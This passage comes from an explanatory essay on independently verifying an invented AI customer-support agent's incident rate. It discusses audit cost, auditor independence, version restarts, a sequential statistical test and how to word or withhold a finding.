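For the invented agent, the verifier could interview staff and reclassify a sample of incidents once a year. Each new version would trigger new tests of the refund cap and privacy check, and a new count of severe incidents. Software could check hashes daily and the mix of tasks weekly. These automated checks matter partly because an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices and reports it.

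### Cost, access and independence

Cost is a serious objection for smaller buyers. The invented agent's 5.2 million tasks a year would cost about $2.2 million at $0.42 each. If this buyer paid for an AAL-1 audit alone, it would add $0.06 to $0.12 per task, raising the average to between $0.48 and $0.54, which could exceed the $0.50 limit. Repeating the audit for a new version every 60 days would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year.

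Brundage and colleagues reply that many customers can rely on the same audit, that automation should lower the cost, and that the higher levels are worthwhile only where mistakes would be very harmful. They concede that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. Sharing is the most convincing of these answers for the buyer, but a shared audit can't show how the agent handles this buyer's customers, so some of the work would remain.

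Developers also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or give thieves a way to steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or monitored devices. They also suggest secure computing environments that hide the tests from the developer and the model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in live use.

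These protections can make an audit harder to check. Illinois allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying, but Brundage and colleagues want records detailed enough for another auditor to reproduce the work. The notes could stay on the developer's premises, with guaranteed access for the second auditor. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable inference.

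The hardest problem is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Platforms also pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Illinois forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues support both rules but consider them insufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is critical.

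The paper recommends standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper calls for progress on alternative ways to pay by the end of 2026, but until these exist, the objection stands. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

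In the invented example, the buyer could choose and pay the verifier. That would remove the developer's main financial influence, though the verifier would still need the developer's cooperation.

### How often the count has to start again

Even a free and fully independent audit can't speed up data collection. Supporting the buyer's claim of fewer than 1 severe incident in 100,000 tasks requires about 300,000 tasks on one version without a severe incident. The invented agent handles about 14,300 tasks a day, so this takes 21 days. If earlier evidence doesn't count, the task count restarts with each new version.

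The next table shows how much of the time the claim lacks support. The right-hand column uses the earlier example in which incident reports arrive 30 days late on average, so the log takes about 44 days to provide the same evidence.

| How long each version lasts | Time without support, if the log is complete at once | Time without support, if reports are late |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100% | 100% |
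| 30 days | 70% | 100% |
| 60 days | 35% | 73% |
| 90 days | 23% | 49% |
| 180 days | 12% | 24% |

If a new version is released every 60 days, about a third of that period passes before the claim is re-established. If versions last less than 21 days, counting alone never re-establishes it.

These are best cases because they assume that no severe incident occurs. An agent that averages one severe incident per million tasks, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of causing at least one in 300,000 tasks. If six versions with this rate followed one another during the year, the chance that all six would pass at the first attempt would be 17%.

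The developer could shorten the gaps by combining several small changes into one release. Customers could also pool their data. With five customers of the same size, the new version would reach 300,000 tasks in about four days. But if each customer's agent has its own instructions, the customers are, strictly speaking, using different versions, so pooling requires a reason to think the differences don't affect severe incidents. The buyer might also stay on the older version until the new one has built up a record elsewhere, unless the update fixes something dangerous.

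The finding can also become stronger in stages. After one clean week, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 33,000 tasks, and it falls to 1 in 67,000 after two weeks and 1 in 100,000 after three. The contract could require an employee to approve large refunds in the first week, and relax this rule as the bound falls. Each stage should have its own stated conclusion, to avoid the problem with repeated looks described earlier.

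### A test that allows repeated looks

A buyer who checks the log every week needs a test that remains valid at every check. One approach, which grew out of work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, keeps a running score of the evidence that the agent is better than the limit.

The buyer first chooses a target rate well below the limit. For the invented agent, the limit is 1 severe incident in 100,000 tasks and the target could be 1 in 500,000. After n tasks with k severe incidents, the score compares how well the two rates explain the record:

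score = (target / limit)^k × e^((limit − target) × n) = (1/5)^k × e^(0.000008 × n)

The score starts at 1. Each clean week of 100,000 tasks multiplies it by 2.2, and each severe incident divides it by 5. The agent passes when the score reaches 20.

The score works like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the agent's true rate is exactly at the limit, gains from clean weeks offset losses from incidents, and the average score stays at 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. An agent at the limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the buyer checks the score after every task, and a worse agent has a smaller chance.

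Suppose a new version of the invented agent has one severe incident in its fourth week:

| Days since release | Tasks | Severe incidents so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100,000 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 200,000 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 21 | 300,000 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 28 | 400,000 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 35 | 500,000 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 42 | 600,000 | 1 | 24.3 |

The agent passes at the weekly check on day 42. Without the incident, it would have passed after about 374,000 tasks, on day 27. Being able to check at any time therefore adds about five days compared with a single check at 300,000 tasks, but it still requires fewer clean tasks than the earlier plan of four checks, which needed 438,000.

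The choice of target affects how quickly different agents can pass. With a target of 1 in a million, an agent with no incidents would need only 333,000 tasks, but each incident would add 256,000. With a target of 1 in 500,000, each incident would add 201,000. The buyer has to choose the target before seeing the data, because picking the most favourable one afterwards would invalidate the 5% limit.

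The score has to restart when the version changes, and a developer could exploit this by releasing a trivial update after every incident. Restarting also gives each bad version another chance to pass. If six versions in a year were all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 26%. To keep that chance to 5% for the whole year, the buyer could raise the passing score from 20 to 120. Each version would then need about 598,000 clean tasks, which would take 42 of the version's 60 days.

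Like the single check, this test relies on a complete log, so late reports should lower the score as soon as they arrive. The validity conditions still apply after the agent passes.

### Wording the finding

The verifier in the invented example now has to state what the 28-day record supports. Suppose the checks on the record went reasonably well. The task count agrees with the supplier's bill, and 40 of 50 planted incidents reached the log, so the detection share is probably at least 66%. The newer version's 200,000 tasks then count as 132,000, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 44,000. A suitable finding might read:

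> This finding concerns version 2 of the support agent, in use from day 15 to day 28. The developer supplied the task list, raw conversations and incident log. The verifier compared them with refund payments and the model supplier's bill, and planted 50 incidents to test the log. Apart from the planted incidents, the log contains no severe incidents in 200,000 tasks. Allowing for incidents the log may have missed, the data are compatible with a rate of up to 1 severe incident in 44,000 tasks, with at least 92.5% confidence. On day 28, the refund cap blocked all 200 test refunds above its limit. Readers may apply this finding until day 88 to the agent in use, provided the five conditions in the annex remain true. The developer must report any failure of a condition within one working day. Version 2 has not handled enough tasks for the verifier to conclude that the rate of severe incidents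 is below 1 in 100,000 tasks. The verifier gives no conclusion on the next 12 months, on holiday gift returns, or on the average cost of a task. The developer has not shown how it selected the 10,000 itemised tasks.

The finding is much weaker than the developer's original claim, but it shows the buyer what to do next. If the version stays the same and no severe incident appears, about 454,000 tasks will have accumulated by the end of day 46. That would support the limit of 1 in 100,000 even with a detection share of 66%. The buyer also needs the full bill and a spending cap to settle the cost question, and simulated tests or last December's records to check gift returns.

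No formula gives the right end date, so day 88 is a judgment. It allows 60 days, the time between releases in the renewal example. With an end date, even a developer that unexpectedly stops releasing versions has to return for a review. A verifier with less confidence in the automated checks should choose an earlier date.

The wording of the finding should also appear wherever the result is published. If the developer states on its website only that an independent verifier found no severe incidents, readers will assume the finding covers whatever version they buy. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary, but with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

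### When to give no conclusion

A verifier should decline to draw a conclusion when the record can't support one in either direction. X's audit report did this by leaving out the company's legal obligations for which there was too little evidence to give any level of assurance.

If the newer version of the invented agent had caused ten severe incidents in 200,000 tasks, the 95% interval for its incident rate would start at 2.4 per 100,000, which is above the buyer's limit. The verifier should then say that the agent fails the limit, because calling the evidence inconclusive would protect the developer from a clear result.

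The verifier should refuse to give a finding if nobody can tell which version handled which tasks, if the developer deleted the raw conversations before anyone could check the incident log, or if the developer picked the window after seeing the results and won't supply the other days. If versions last less than 21 days, the verifier should decline to give a rate for the current version but could still report on the refund cap or the release process.

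When refusing to give a finding, the verifier should name the missing evidence and say who withheld it, if anyone did. Otherwise a developer with a bad record could do better by hiding it than by handing it over. If the invented developer refused, without a good reason, to release the raw conversations, the verifier should say so in the first paragraph, and the buyer should assume that the conversations might contain severe incidents.
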